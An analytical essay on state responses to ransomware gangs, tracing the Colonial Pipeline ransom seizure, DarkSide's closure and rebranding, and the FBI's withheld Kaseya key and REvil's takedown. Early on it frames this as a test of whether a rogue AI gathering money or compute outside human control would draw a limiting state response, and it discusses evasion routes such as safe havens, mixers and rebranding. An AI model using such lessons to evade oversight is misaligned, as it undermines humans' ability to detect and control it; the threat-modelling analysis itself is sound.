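# Government escalation after ransomware attacks on pipelines and hospitals

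## How ransomware gangs work and what governments can do to them

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. By 2013, the makers of a program called CryptoLocker had combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency, digital money that moves without a bank, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency in the NCSC's *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023). Attackers mostly locked single computers until around 2018, when they turned to whole organisations because a company that cannot work will pay far more than a household. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) cites an estimate of $1.1 billion in ransoms for 2023 from Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency.

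Police treat most of these attacks as routine crime. A few become national events, such as the attacks on the Colonial Pipeline fuel line and the software company Kaseya in 2021, or on the medical-payments company Change Healthcare in 2024. These events bear on the claim that an outlaw who becomes visible enough draws a concentrated response from the state, which limits the outlaw's growth. The visibility threshold is the supposed level of public notice or harm at which a government moves from routine policing to a concentrated response. The claim also matters for rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control and gathers money or computing power for its own ends. Such a system could not get very far if states reliably noticed it and hit back. Ransomware gangs are a reasonable place to check the claim because they already operate as outlaws online and leave a long public trail.

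### The business, step by step

The most common way to run a gang is ransomware-as-a-service. An operator maintains the software, the payment system and the brand, and independent attackers, called affiliates, use them to attack victims. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and foreign partners wrote in a 2023 advisory that affiliates pay through an upfront fee, a subscription, a cut of the profits or some mixture.

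Affiliates break in by scanning the internet for unpatched devices, trying stolen passwords, or buying access from a broker. According to the NCSC, brokers buy stolen logins in bulk, check that they work, look up the size and revenue of the companies they belong to, and resell the good ones for thousands of dollars. Criminals mostly collect access on a large scale first and then pick out victims who look able to pay. The NCSC adds that modern supply chains are too complex for attackers to know whether a given company keeps a hospital or a utility running, so a gang can become notorious by accident.

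Once inside, the affiliate spreads through the network with tools that administrators and security testers also use, copies sensitive data and encrypts the files. The operator's web portal supplies a build of the ransomware with its own encryption keys, and most builds also delete local backups. The affiliate then threatens to keep the files locked and publish the stolen data unless the victim pays. The data would appear on the gang's leak site, a website where it names its victims. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Meurs in which victims paid ransoms 5.5 times larger when the attacker had taken data. Some gangs skip the encryption and rely only on the threat of a leak when they attack law firms and healthcare providers, where privacy matters most.

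A victim that decides to pay usually hires a negotiator, who haggles with the affiliate through the gang's portal. The negotiator then buys Bitcoin, the cryptocurrency used in most of these cases, and sends it to an address the gang provides. Cable and colleagues collected 1,013 such addresses, which had received $917 million in total. The median payment was $254,000 and the mean was $905,000, so a small number of very large ransoms bring in much of the money.

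The operator and affiliate then split the ransom. LockBit, for years one of the largest gangs, advertised an 80% share for affiliates, and the payments that Cable and colleagues traced largely fit that figure. Affiliates tend to keep a larger share of larger ransoms, which suggests that skilled attackers have bargaining power. According to the NCSC, operators usually took about 45% until competition pushed their cut down. That is more than they took in most of the traced payments. NetWalker, another gang, let its affiliates keep between 50% and 95%.

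LockBit let affiliates collect the ransom and pass on the operators' cut, according to CISA, whereas other operators pay themselves first. Operators who collect first can run an exit scam, in which they close the business and keep the money they owe affiliates. Meurs and colleagues describe gangs that covered up exit scams by falsely claiming the police had arrested them. A gang's claim that law enforcement shut it down is therefore weak evidence that this happened.

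Some gangs work differently. Conti paid most of its attackers a salary plus commission. Less skilled criminals buy or copy the code. The source code of one strain, Dharma, was on sale for as little as $2,000, and insiders have leaked LockBit's and Conti's code for anyone to use. The NCSC judges that writing ransomware is not hard. An operator mainly sells a working business with a reputation for handing over the decryption key once the victim has paid.

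### What Bitcoin gives away

Two facts about Bitcoin explain how governments can sometimes get ransom money back, and why they often cannot.

Bitcoin runs on a shared public ledger that, as the US Department of Justice explained in a court filing, records every transaction ever made. The ledger lists addresses, which work roughly like anonymous account numbers, but no names, so tracing a ransom means attaching names to addresses. An investigator starts from an address that a victim has reported, follows the coins onward, and looks for habits such as pooling several ransoms or dividing a payment at a round percentage. Cable and colleagues also looked at where ransoms came from. They found that a large share of known ransoms came from two groups of addresses, which they took to belong to a single negotiator, and searched the other payments from those groups for more ransoms. When they checked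 their full dataset against labels from a tracing firm whose data they had not used, only 8 of the 1,013 addresses looked like mistakes.

The same method can also suggest that two gangs are the same people. Cable and colleagues compared pairs of ransom payments and divided the money that ended up in common destinations by the total money in both, giving a score from 0 (no overlap) to 1. Conti's payments overlapped heavily with those of Ryuk, Black Basta, Royal and Akira, which fits earlier reports that some of these were rebrands, with the same people working under a new gang name. Overlap is only suggestive, because affiliates move between gangs, and one busy affiliate or a shared money launderer could produce some of it.

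The other fact is that whoever holds an address's private key, which the US Department of Justice calls the "rough equivalent of a password", can move its coins. Nobody can order a Bitcoin transfer reversed, as a court might order a bank to reverse a payment. So a government can trace a ransom perfectly and still recover nothing. To take the coins, it has to obtain the key or wait until the gang moves them to an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and will freeze an account if the police ask. Gangs try to prevent this by using exchanges that ignore signs of crime, or by sending coins through mixers, services that scramble many people's payments together, but only 42% of the addresses in the dataset sent money to a mixer.

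### Why arrest is usually out of reach

Russian-language criminals who run ransomware as a service carry out most of the high-profile cyber attacks on Britain, according to the National Crime Agency, and many of the best-known gang leaders live in Russia. Article 61 of *The Constitution of the Russian Federation* forbids extraditing Russian citizens. That rule alone does not create a safe haven, meaning a country that tolerates a gang and will not arrest or extradite its members. A British minister told the House of Lords that many of Britain's EU partners had similar provisions (Hansard, 1995). A country with such a rule can still prosecute its citizens at home. Russia has mostly not done so, and its courts have given suspended sentences to several of the hackers its police did arrest.

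How deliberate this is remains disputed. The National Crime Agency judged in 2023 that some of the gangs have links with the Russian state, but that these very probably go no further than tolerance in most cases. Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on cyber threats, goes further in *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) and describes a market that the state manages. It notes that Russian investigators claimed nearly 100 arrests connected with a group of money-laundering services within about a week of Western action against those services in 2024, while senior gang figures whom Germany had publicly named stayed free. Leaked chats suggest that some of those figures had dealings with Russian intelligence. The company treats this evidence as indicative, not as proof, and I think that is about right, because rivalry between agencies or bribery could also explain the pattern of arrests.

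The dispute matters for the visibility claim because foreign pressure after a notorious attack might get Russian protection withdrawn if that protection depends on how useful a gang is and how much trouble it causes. If Russian officials are merely indifferent, foreign governments have less leverage. Gangs behave as though the protection has conditions. Operators have long told affiliates not to attack Russia or other former Soviet states, and since May 2024 Recorded Future has seen them extend the ban to the whole BRICS group, which includes China, India and Brazil.

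Western police can still arrest people who travel, or who live in countries that cooperate, such as Ukraine. Affiliates are more exposed to arrest than operators who stay at home. But the National Crime Agency concedes that investigating a single attack "will rarely be productive in itself", and it now focuses more on disrupting the ransomware business.

### What a government can take away

Any state action against a gang counts as an intervention. Meurs and colleagues distinguish five kinds, and it helps to add hacking by armed forces or intelligence agencies. Each takes something different:

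- Arrest takes people, and leaves those still free wondering how much the police know.
- Sanctions (asset freezes and travel bans on named individuals) take anonymity, and scare off partners.
- Seizing or freezing cryptocurrency takes ransoms the gang has already collected.
- Releasing a decryptor, a key or program that restores encrypted files, takes away the victims' main reason to pay, until the gang changes its software.
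- A takedown, the seizure or disabling of a gang's servers, takes the machinery of extortion and forces the gang to rebuild.
- Military or intelligence hacking takes the gang's control of its own systems, ideally before the next attack.

Meurs and colleagues draw on situational crime prevention, a theory that criminals respond to opportunity. Arrests and sanctions raise the risk of the crime, seizures and decryptors lower its reward, and takedowns raise the effort it takes. The only takedowns on their public list are those of leak sites, because police seldom announce other kinds, and secret hacking appears only if someone discloses it. A government may therefore have done more to a gang than the list shows.

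Most of these measures fall on the operator, but the affiliates hold the skills and often the access to victims, and they can go elsewhere. The NCSC observes that police action can make a brand unpopular and send its affiliates to competitors. A government can therefore destroy a gang while most of its attackers keep working.

### Three ways the claim could fail

"Visibility draws a response that limits growth" runs together three propositions, and each can be true while the next is false.

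The trigger test is whether a highly visible attack brings on a response that the gang would not otherwise have faced. It needs a measure of visibility that does not depend on the response, such as fuel shortages, cancelled operations or days of headlines. Otherwise the claim that visible attacks trigger escalation cannot be disproved, because anyone can say that an attack which drew no reaction was not visible enough. An attack of similar harm that met only routine policing would count against the claim, as would a response that officials had planned before the attack.

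A rival explanation is that police pursue the gangs with the most victims. Meurs and colleagues found that, among 134 gangs, those with more victims, and more large companies among them, were more likely to face an intervention. The number of victims in critical sectors made no detectable difference. This is only mild evidence against the visibility claim, because their analysis counts victims, so a pipeline that supplies half a coast counts the same as any other energy firm. Gang operators seem to believe in something like a threshold. Many forbid affiliates to attack hospitals or critical infrastructure, and the NCSC interprets those rules as a way of managing police attention.

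The damage test is whether the response hurts the gang. The usual measure, which Meurs and colleagues use, is whether the gang then stops, continues or rebrands, judging by the victims named on its leak site. A gang that keeps listing victims at its old pace, or that had already closed before the police acted, would count against a claim of damage. The average ransomware strain lasted 265 days in 2020 and only 70 in 2022, according to figures Meurs and colleagues cite, so some gangs that vanish after an intervention would have vanished anyway.

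Leak sites are also a skewed measure of ransomware attacks. They leave out victims who paid quickly, and CISA warns that a name can appear months after the attack. The number of names can even rise because an intervention is working, since persuading more victims to refuse payment should, for a while, put more of them on the site.

The growth test asks whether the outlaw ends up smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the answer depends on what one counts as the outlaw. I find it hard to see how to choose, so the evidence has to cover three levels:

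- The brand is the easiest to follow, through its leak site. Continued growth under the same name would count against the claim.
- The people behind the brand may carry on under another name. Shared funds or reused code, followed by a recovery in income, would show that the response had cost them a name and some time.
- The trade as a whole includes every gang and affiliate. If total payments and victim numbers keep climbing while individual gangs fall, the response has moved the crime around without shrinking it.

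A decline in ransom payments does not prove that the claim passes the growth test either. Payments can also fall because companies keep better backups or because a war scatters the criminals, and across the whole trade it is very hard to separate those causes from the effects of policing.

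## Colonial Pipeline, 2021: the recovered ransom and DarkSide's closure

The Colonial Pipeline runs 5,500 miles between Texas and New York and carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 its owner shut it for six days after a ransomware attack by an affiliate of a gang called DarkSide, and petrol stations along the coast ran dry. A month after the attack, the US government announced that it had recovered most of the ransom. DarkSide had closed before the recovery, so the recovery did not cause the closure. The people who ran DarkSide kept their share of the money.

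### From the break-in to the shortage

DarkSide had operated only since August 2020. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic, estimated in *US Authorities Seize the Affiliate’s Share of the DarkSide Ransom* (2021) that the group had received more than $90 million in ransoms since October 2020.

According to Courthouse News, the attacker got into Colonial's network on 29 April 2021 through an account on its virtual private network, which lets staff log in remotely. The attacker took about 100 gigabytes of data before locking the computers. ISACA's *Did the FBI Hack Bitcoin* reports that an employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May.

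The ransomware hit Colonial's business computers, and the company itself shut down the pipeline. VICE's *How Did the Feds Seize the Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Bitcoins* describes the shutdown as a precaution. The shutdown made DarkSide notorious, though the group may not have foreseen it.

Colonial told the FBI about the attack the same day. On 8 May it paid the gang about 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.3 million according to the FBI and $4.4 million according to most later accounts. Despite the payment, the pipeline stayed shut for several more days. Drivers began panic buying, and prices jumped.

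On 10 May the FBI named DarkSide as the gang responsible. According to CrowdStrike's *DarkSide Pipeline Attack Shakes Up the Ransomware-as-a-Service Landscape*, President Biden said that US intelligence had no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but did have evidence that the attackers were in Russia. DarkSide claimed on its leak site that day that it had no ties to any government and wanted only money. Biden promised to pursue the gang. On 13 May, six days after the ransom note, DarkSide told its affiliates that it was closing.

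These measures of harm (the share of fuel, the length of the outage, the panic buying) are all independent of the government's actions, so the attack meets the trigger test's condition for a visible event.

### Following the coins

On 7 June the Justice Department announced that it had seized 63.7 bitcoins. The evidence for the seizure is an eight-page affidavit by an agent of the FBI (2021), who asked a federal judge in California for a warrant. It calls Colonial "Victim X" and hides the first part of each Bitcoin address. The agent began with the address that Colonial had reported on 8 May and read the rest from the public ledger:

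| Date in 2021 | Movement | Bitcoins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Two payments arrive at the address the gang gave Colonial | 75.0005 |
| 8 May | The coins pass through a second address and collect at a third | 75.0000 |
| 8 May | One transaction divides them between two new addresses | 63.75 and 11.25 |
| 9 May | Nearly all of the larger part moves on, to an address in a wallet with at least 23 others | 63.70 |
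| 27 May | Coins from that wallet move to a final address | 69.60 |

The two amounts that reached the third address add up to 75 coins, to the eighth decimal place. Someone, or more probably the gang's payment software, first made a round sum and then split it 85 to 15, a pattern that tracers look for.

The traced funds had reached one bitcoin address by 27 May, and an FBI agent wrote that the FBI in northern California held its private key. Judge Laurel Beeler approved a warrant to seize the funds on 7 June, and someone emptied the address at about 1.40 p.m. Eastern time that day.

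Outsiders could check much of this on the ledger. Robinson published the full final address, which matches the part visible in the affidavit. Wolfram also looked up the address in *DarkSide Update* (2021) and found that the coins had left it on 7 June. Robinson noticed another 5.9 coins moving with the 63.7 and thought the affidavit had not mentioned them, but its 27 May total of 69.6 coins includes them. The affidavit does not give their source, and they may have come from other victims.

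### How the FBI came to hold the key

The affidavit does not explain how the FBI got the key. An FBI official would not confirm the method to reporters, saying only that the location of a Bitcoin wallet "doesn't matter".

The final address in the table may have been the FBI's own. If so, agents got into the gang's wallet in late May and moved everything in it to an address they had just created, and the warrant of 7 June let them keep the coins. Most press coverage assumed instead that the address belonged to the gang and that the FBI had somehow obtained its key.

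Three details are consistent with this. First, the coins arrived on 27 May and did not move again until the day of the warrant. Second, Chainalysis, whose software the FBI used, dated the seizure of the 69.6 coins to 28 May, according to TechTarget's *FBI seized Colonial Pipeline ransom from DarkSide affiliate* (2022). The one-day difference could come from time zones. Third, a passage of the affidavit appears to be blacked out just before the sentence on the 27 May transfer. None of this is conclusive, and Robinson presumed only that the authorities emptied the address on 7 June.

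On either reading, the FBI needed a way into something that the gang controlled. Nick Neuman, who runs a Bitcoin security company called Casa, offered VICE three possibilities:

- The wallet was with an exchange or a storage service that had computers in California, which a court could order to hand over the coins. Neuman called this "a pretty rookie mistake" if the attackers had made it.
- The attackers kept the keys on a server they had rented in the United States, and the FBI compelled the hosting company to give it up. Neuman found this a reasonable guess.
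- Agents found the attackers in California and took the device that stored the keys. He thought this the least likely.

He ruled out the FBI having broken Bitcoin's encryption, which he thought would have required a secret, working quantum computer. The first two guesses rely on the warrant's description of the coins as property in northern California. If the FBI had already moved them to its own address there, that description doesn't show where the gang had kept them. The FBI may also have had an informant or a lead from an earlier case. Chainalysis traced the same affiliate to NetWalker, a gang that police had disrupted in January 2021, so investigators may already have known something about this person.

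How the FBI recovered the money affects how far the case can be generalised. If the affiliate was careless with a rented server, the recovery was partly luck, and a more careful criminal would have kept the money. If the FBI had a source inside the gang, or a technique that works on any wallet, the threat to other gangs was much greater. The FBI had an interest in letting criminals fear the second possibility. Its deputy director, Paul Abbate, said that no place was beyond the bureau's reach, but the public record does not support a claim that broad.

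### Whose money it was, and how much

The government recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins that Colonial had paid, or 85%. Those coins were worth $2.3 million on 7 June, a little over half of the $4.3 million that the FBI gave as the value of the full ransom on 8 May. The share was smaller in dollars because Bitcoin's price had fallen by 37% between those dates, from about $57,000 to about $36,000 a coin, as calculated from these figures.

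Robinson concluded that the seized coins belonged to the affiliate. DarkSide's software had split the ransom into 63.75 and 11.25 coins, and affiliates usually keep the larger part. Chainalysis reached the same conclusion, though it traced the whole ransom to DarkSide's administrators, who then passed on the affiliate's 85%. The identification rests on the usual division of ransoms and on the link to NetWalker, and nobody has publicly named the affiliate. Still, no other explanation accounts for such an exact split. The seizure did not include the operators' 11.25 coins, worth about $400,000 on 7 June.

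The operators also had other money. Elliptic's *DarkSide bitcoins on the move following government cyberattack against REvil ransomware group* (2021) reported in October that about $7 million in bitcoin held by DarkSide had started to move for the first time since the day the group closed. CoinDesk's *Almost $7M in Bitcoin Held by Colonial Pipeline Attacker Is on the* (2021) described this as DarkSide's share of the Colonial ransom. That cannot be right, because the share was 11.25 coins, which would be worth $7 million only at more than $600,000 each, about 17 times the June price. Most of the $7 million must have come from other victims.

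The $2.3 million recovered was under 3% of the more than $90 million that DarkSide collected from around 50 victims, by Elliptic's count. The affiliate lost proportionally more, but it had received 595 bitcoins from NetWalker in four payments in mid-2020, more than nine times what the FBI seized. By the damage test, the seizure deprived one attacker of the proceeds of one attack. It may also have frightened others, but nobody can measure that effect from the ledger.

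### Why DarkSide closed

DarkSide explained its closure in a message of 13 May, which Intel 471 (2021), a company that monitors criminal forums, obtained and translated. The operators wrote that a couple of hours earlier they had lost the leak site, the payment server and the servers that delivered stolen data. They said the hosting company would tell them only that this had happened "at the request of law enforcement authorities". A few hours after that, they wrote, someone had moved the money on the payment server, both the operators' and the affiliates', to an unknown account. They said they were ending the affiliate programme "in view of the above and due to the pressure from the US".

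At least three explanations fit this message.

The first possibility is that the message was true and a police force or intelligence agency took the servers. The detail about the hosting company is specific, and VICE noted that a raid on the servers could also explain how the FBI later got a private key. But the message named no agency or country, and when the Department of Justice announced the recovery in June, it praised its own methods at length without mentioning servers. The affiliate's 63.7 coins also stayed in the same wallet from 9 May until 27 May. An agency that already had their key on 13 May would have taken a serious risk by leaving them there for two weeks, because the affiliate could have moved them at any moment. The FBI more likely got the key later, or from somewhere else.

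Another explanation is an exit scam, with an invented raid as cover. SecurityWeek's *DarkSide Ransomware Shutdown* reported that FireEye, a security company, could not confirm the gang's claims and warned of this possibility. Gangs had lied about police action before. Elliptic also found that $7 million lay untouched from 13 May until October, which looks odd if a government had taken DarkSide's funds. A government would more likely have announced the seizure than started moving the coins after an attack on another gang, so someone in DarkSide probably kept at least part of the money.

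However, the operators told affiliates that they would use their deposit at XSS, a Russian-language criminal forum, to pay everyone by about 23 May. They would have had little reason to tell creditors about the deposit if they had planned to disappear with it. Phipps and Nurse (2026), in *Inside ransomware groups*, conclude from a review of more than 500 sources on three other gangs that DarkSide's closure was not an exit scam. They see it as part of a wider habit among gangs of dropping a brand when it becomes inconvenient.

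The third explanation is that the operators had attracted a president's attention and decided to disappear, and a police raid, real or invented, gave them a respectable reason. Others in the ransomware trade also pulled back that week, without claiming a raid. The XSS forum banned ransomware business, and two other gangs, REvil and Avaddon, announced limits on whom their affiliates could attack. The XSS administrator complained of "too much publicity", according to Krebs on Security, the journalist Brian Krebs's site. Intel 471 thought the operators were mostly trying to get out of the spotlight and would come back under new names.

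The public evidence does not settle which explanation is right. In all of them, the notoriety of the Colonial attack led to the closure, whether by provoking a raid, frightening the operators or giving them an excuse to leave, and this matters for the visibility claim. The explanations differ on whether the state acted against DarkSide itself before 13 May. If it did not, the threat of a response was enough to close the brand, and operators reacting to a threat can choose to close the business in good order and start another.

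The closure did little for victims. In Intel 471's translation, the operators gave the decryptors to the affiliates, who would then be "free to communicate" with the victims as they liked, although some early reports said DarkSide was releasing the decryptors to the victim companies. An affiliate could keep demanding payment and no longer had to share it with DarkSide.

### What changed in Washington, and what was already under way

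The US government took several domestic steps in the month after the attack, and only some of them were a response to it.

Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May, while the shortage was still in the news. It set security requirements for federal agencies and the companies that sell them software. Officials had been working on it since the December 2020 discovery of the SolarWinds breach, an espionage campaign that reached government networks through a software supplier. The Colonial attack probably had more effect on the attention the order received than on its contents.

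In direct response to the attack, the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security as well as airports, announced a directive for the owners of critical pipelines on 27 May. They had to report cyber attacks to CISA within 12 hours and appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time. Until then the agency had relied on voluntary guidelines. A second directive in July ordered the owners to take specific protective measures. These rules made pipelines harder to attack but did not target DarkSide or any other gang.

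The Justice Department changed its priorities on 3 June, when Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco told federal prosecutors to report ransomware cases "in the same way that we report critical threats to our national security", according to her memo, quoted in The Record's *DOJ officials say they recovered most of the Colonial ransomware payment*. By then a second attack, on the meat company JBS, had disrupted food supplies, so the Colonial attack alone cannot explain the memo. The White House also urged companies that week to improve their defences.

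The Ransomware and Digital Extortion Task Force recovered the ransom in its first operation of this kind. The Justice Department had set it up in April 2021, a few weeks before the attack on Colonial. Abbate said on 7 June that the FBI had been investigating DarkSide since 2020, according to the news report *Feds seize $2.3M in cryptocurrency wallet*. The bureau was tracking more than 100 ransomware gangs at the time.

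This weakens the case that the attack triggered the response, since the investigators, the task force and the legal powers were already in place. The attack's visibility may have changed how the government used them. DarkSide had collected ransoms from dozens of companies while the FBI was investigating it. The government announced no recovery of those payments, but it recovered Colonial's within a month. Krebs on Security (2021) published a comment that day noting that the seizure covered only the Colonial ransom.

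Colonial also reported the attack faster than many victims do. It called the FBI on the day it found the ransom note and handed over the payment address a day later, and Monaco publicly thanked it for doing so. An obscure company that reported as quickly might have got its money back too. I would still guess that the FBI gave the case more time because a pipeline had stopped, but one case cannot separate the effect of quick reporting from that of the shutdown.

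### From DarkSide to BlackMatter to ALPHV

A gang called BlackMatter began operating on 31 July 2021, eleven weeks after DarkSide's closing message. One of its first known victims paid a $4 million ransom and received a decryptor. Security Affairs reported that Fabian Wosar, chief technology officer of the security company Emsisoft, examined the decryptor and found the same unusual encryption routines that DarkSide had used. One was a custom version of Salsa20, a standard cipher, and another was a version of RSA encryption that Wosar had seen only in DarkSide's software.

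That DarkSide became BlackMatter is about as well established as such links get without an arrest. Shared code alone does not prove that the same people were involved, but the custom routines and the short gap between the two groups both point to the same operators, and the later ALPHV gang treated the two names as one business.

DarkSide's coins were seized before the gang rebranded as BlackMatter, although Meurs and colleagues date the seizure after the rebrand. The coins moved in late May and the seizure was announced on 7 June, after DarkSide had closed but nearly eight weeks before BlackMatter opened. The seizure therefore cannot have caused the closure, and it did not prevent the gang's return. It could have been one reason for the operators to change their name, although they had already given up the old one.

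BlackMatter lasted until November 2021. Emsisoft, a private company, did much of the damage by finding a flaw in the ransomware and quietly using it to unlock victims' files, which cost the gang and its affiliates millions of dollars in ransoms. Police also seized servers, according to BleepingComputer's *BlackCat ALPHV ransomware linked to BlackMatter DarkSide gangs*, which attributes the end of both DarkSide and BlackMatter to pressure from US and international police.

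ALPHV, which many researchers call BlackCat, appeared the same month. The evidence for this link is weaker. ALPHV's developers wrote their program from scratch in Rust, a programming language that ransomware authors had rarely used, so there was no shared code for Wosar to find. He did see similarities in its features and configuration files, and thought the same group was behind it.

A LockBit representative also called ALPHV a rebrand of DarkSide and BlackMatter, but LockBit was a competitor and had a reason to damage a rival's name. ALPHV's operators admitted a connection in an interview but said they had only been affiliates of the earlier gangs. Brett Callow, an analyst at Emsisoft, thought they were the old operators, trying to escape the bad reputation they got from a mistake that had cost their affiliates so much money.

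In 2022 the FBI wrote that many of ALPHV's developers and money launderers had links to DarkSide and BlackMatter, as quoted in BleepingComputer's *BlackCat ransomware breached at least 60 entities worldwide*. Krebs on Security (2023) gives a looser account, in which ALPHV recruited operators from several gangs, including REvil. Phipps and Nurse call DarkSide one of ALPHV's predecessors. The safest conclusion is that some experienced people went from DarkSide to ALPHV, and that nobody has shown publicly whether DarkSide's leaders were among them.

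The growth test gives a different result at each of its three levels. The DarkSide brand shut down within a week of the Colonial Pipeline attack. The people behind it returned in eleven weeks with their share of the ransoms, and some of them probably went on to ALPHV, which had attacked more than 1,000 organisations by the end of 2023. One gang's closure can show very little about whether ransomware as a whole grew.

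The Colonial Pipeline experience did not keep DarkSide's successors from attacking fuel companies. Early in 2022, ALPHV attacked two German companies, the fuel distributor Oiltanking and the oil supplier Mabanaft, and disrupted supplies again. Its operators said they could not control whom their affiliates attacked.

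## Kaseya, 2021: the withheld key and the end of REvil

The limits REvil put on its affiliates in the week DarkSide closed did not last long. By early June 2021 the gang had attacked the meat producer JBS, which reportedly paid $11 million. On 2 July an affiliate used a flaw in software from Kaseya, a Florida company, to lock the computers of up to 1,500 businesses at once. REvil shut down for good in October, after its operators discovered that someone had broken into their servers.

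The end of REvil is much better documented than the end of DarkSide, because US officials described the hacking of REvil's servers to reporters and one of the gang's leaders posted about it as it happened. It is less clear whether the Kaseya attack provoked the hacking, since investigators may already have been inside the servers.

REvil's operators had probably changed names once before. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a gang called GandCrab closed in May 2019, boasting that its members had proved one could "do evil and get off scot-free". REvil appeared at about the same time, and many experts concluded that it was GandCrab reorganised. The group was apparently willing to drop a successful brand long before it drew a president's attention.

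### One flaw, up to 1,500 businesses

Kaseya sells VSA, a program technicians use to manage computers remotely. Many of its customers are managed service providers, firms that run the computers of small businesses such as dentists' offices and restaurants. The attacker exploited a flaw in the version of VSA that service firms ran on their own servers, as CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* explained at the time. The attacker took over those servers and used VSA, which can install software on the machines it manages, to send ransomware to the clients' computers without breaking into each client separately.

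Kaseya learned of the attack at about 2 p.m. on the Friday of the 4 July holiday weekend. It switched off its hosted version of VSA and told customers to shut down theirs. CRN's *Kaseya Ransomware* gives the final count of victims as 56 of Kaseya's 37,000 service firms and about 1,500 of their clients, though other reports put the number of firms at 54 or nearly 60. Kaseya estimated that its customers served at least 800,000 small businesses, so the attack reached fewer than one in 500 of them. REvil demanded $70 million for a universal decryptor that would unlock every victim's files, but Kaseya never paid.

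The Kaseya attack had far more victims than the Colonial attack but did less harm to the public. Der Spiegel counted affected businesses in at least 17 countries, according to LB.ua's *Німеччина оголосила у міжнародний розшук двох російських хакерів* (2026). President Biden said on 6 July that the attack seemed to have caused "minimal damage to U.S. businesses", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported, and Kaseya said that it had not affected critical infrastructure. The attack caused no regional shortages, but its scale and timing drew attention.

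### The key the FBI kept

On 21 July, 19 days after the attack, the FBI gave Kaseya a key that could unlock the victims' files. The Washington Post reported in September that the bureau had held the key for almost three weeks after obtaining it through access to REvil's servers. CRN's *FBI Delayed Helping Kaseya Ransomware Victims For Weeks* summarises the Post's explanation that the FBI was planning an operation against REvil and did not want to warn the gang. REvil's websites went offline on 13 July, before the operation could begin.

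Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, defended the delay on two grounds. First, because criminals had written the software, the bureau had to check that the key worked and would not put anything harmful on victims' computers. Second, several agencies and allies had decided together how to help the most victims while doing the most damage to a gang that was still attacking others. An official told the Post that the choice was between the key's value to current victims and the value of a longer operation against the criminals.

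Testing probably explains little of the delay. Kaseya asked Emsisoft to build a new decryption tool around the key, and the work took only minutes, according to MSSP Alert's *FBI Withheld REvil Ransomware Decryptor Key As Some MSPs Suffered Encryption*. Kaseya released the tool the next day.

The key came too late to help many victims. Joshua Justice, who owns JustTech, a Maryland service firm with about 120 affected clients, told the Post that he had already begun rebuilding all their systems. He said his staff worked 18-hour shifts for more than a month and clients had cried to him about losing their businesses. Kaseya did not know how many of the service firms ever used the key, and many had restored their files from backups. In a letter signed by its Democratic chairwoman and its senior Republican, the House Oversight Committee (2021) asked Wray for the legal and policy reasons for the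 delay and pointed out that schools and hospitals had lost time and money during a pandemic.

The FBI kept the key secret to protect an operation against REvil, but it continued to do so for eight days after the gang went offline on 13 July. REvil never worked out where the key had come from. On 9 September one of its members wrote on a criminal forum that a coder had accidentally released a universal key by clicking the wrong button. The gang then kept using servers that investigators had already entered, which it would hardly have done if it had suspected them. The secrecy was therefore useful in October, though not in the operation for which the FBI had kept it.

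This doesn't show that victims had to wait 19 days. Releasing the key on 21 July did not expose the investigators, and releasing it earlier might not have either. The counter-argument is that before 13 July the gang was still running its sites and waiting for its $70 million, and a working key would have been harder to explain as a coder's mistake.

### Why the gang disappeared in July

REvil went offline eleven days after the Kaseya attack and four days after Biden pressed Russian President Vladimir Putin by phone to act against ransomware gangs. Many observers suspected a connection to the call. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, listed Russian pressure among the possible causes and said of the United States, "I don't think it was us", according to The Moscow Times (2021). The Post later reported that the US government had played no part.

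*REvil Is Down* (Alperovitch and Ward, 2021) gives the gang's own explanation for its shutdown, drawn from its forum posts. REvil's public representative, who called himself Unknown, disappeared without warning after the Kaseya attack. His partners took the servers offline while they tried to find out whether the police had him, and after several months of silence they presumed he was dead.

German police now say that Unknown is Daniil Shchukin, a 31-year-old Russian who they think is living in Russia. Krebs on Security matched the police photographs to pictures of a 2023 birthday party in the Russian city of Krasnodar, partly by the man's watch. If the identification is right, Unknown did not die, and he left his partners when REvil was drawing the most attention. He may have been frightened, rich enough to stop, or told to leave by a Russian official, but no public evidence shows which.

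His departure was bad for some victims. Brett Callow of Emsisoft warned at the time that if a gang's systems went down, companies with locked files would be unable to buy a key.

### Two accounts of the October operation

A REvil leader known as 0_neday and some colleagues restored the gang's websites from backups in September. They claimed at least eight new victims within a few weeks. On 16 September the security company Bitdefender released a free decryptor for everyone REvil had attacked before 13 July, which deprived the gang of any ransoms it still hoped to collect from them.

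On 17 October, 0_neday wrote that someone had hijacked the gang's web addresses. Hours later he added that the server was compromised, that "they are looking for me", and that he was leaving. REvil stopped recruiting affiliates and negotiating ransoms soon afterwards.

Reuters explained the shutdown a few days later, in a story that Claims Journal carried in full. A former official and three private experts who worked with the US government described a joint effort by the FBI, the Secret Service, allied countries and Cyber Command, the part of the US military that conducts hacking operations. A foreign partner had broken into REvil's network, and investigators already controlled some of its internal systems. When 0_neday restored the backups, he restarted those systems and let the investigators back in.

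Alperovitch and Ward, writing in November for the national-security site Lawfare, attribute the break-in to the foreign partner and the disruption to Cyber Command. The partner secretly entered the servers, probably to collect intelligence, and obtained the decryption key and the private keys to REvil's websites. Those sites ran on Tor, a network that hides where a website is hosted. Anyone with a Tor site's private key can put up another site at the same address. Cyber Command used the stolen keys to put up a second copy of the Happy Blog, REvil's leak site, and the conflict between the two copies kept visitors out.

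REvil's members realised that someone had their Tor keys, but they searched the servers, found nothing, and carried on sending decryptors to victims who had paid. A day later they searched again and found traces of the earlier break-in. They had treated losing the leak site as a nuisance, but they quit at once when they learned that an intruder had been inside for months and might know their names.

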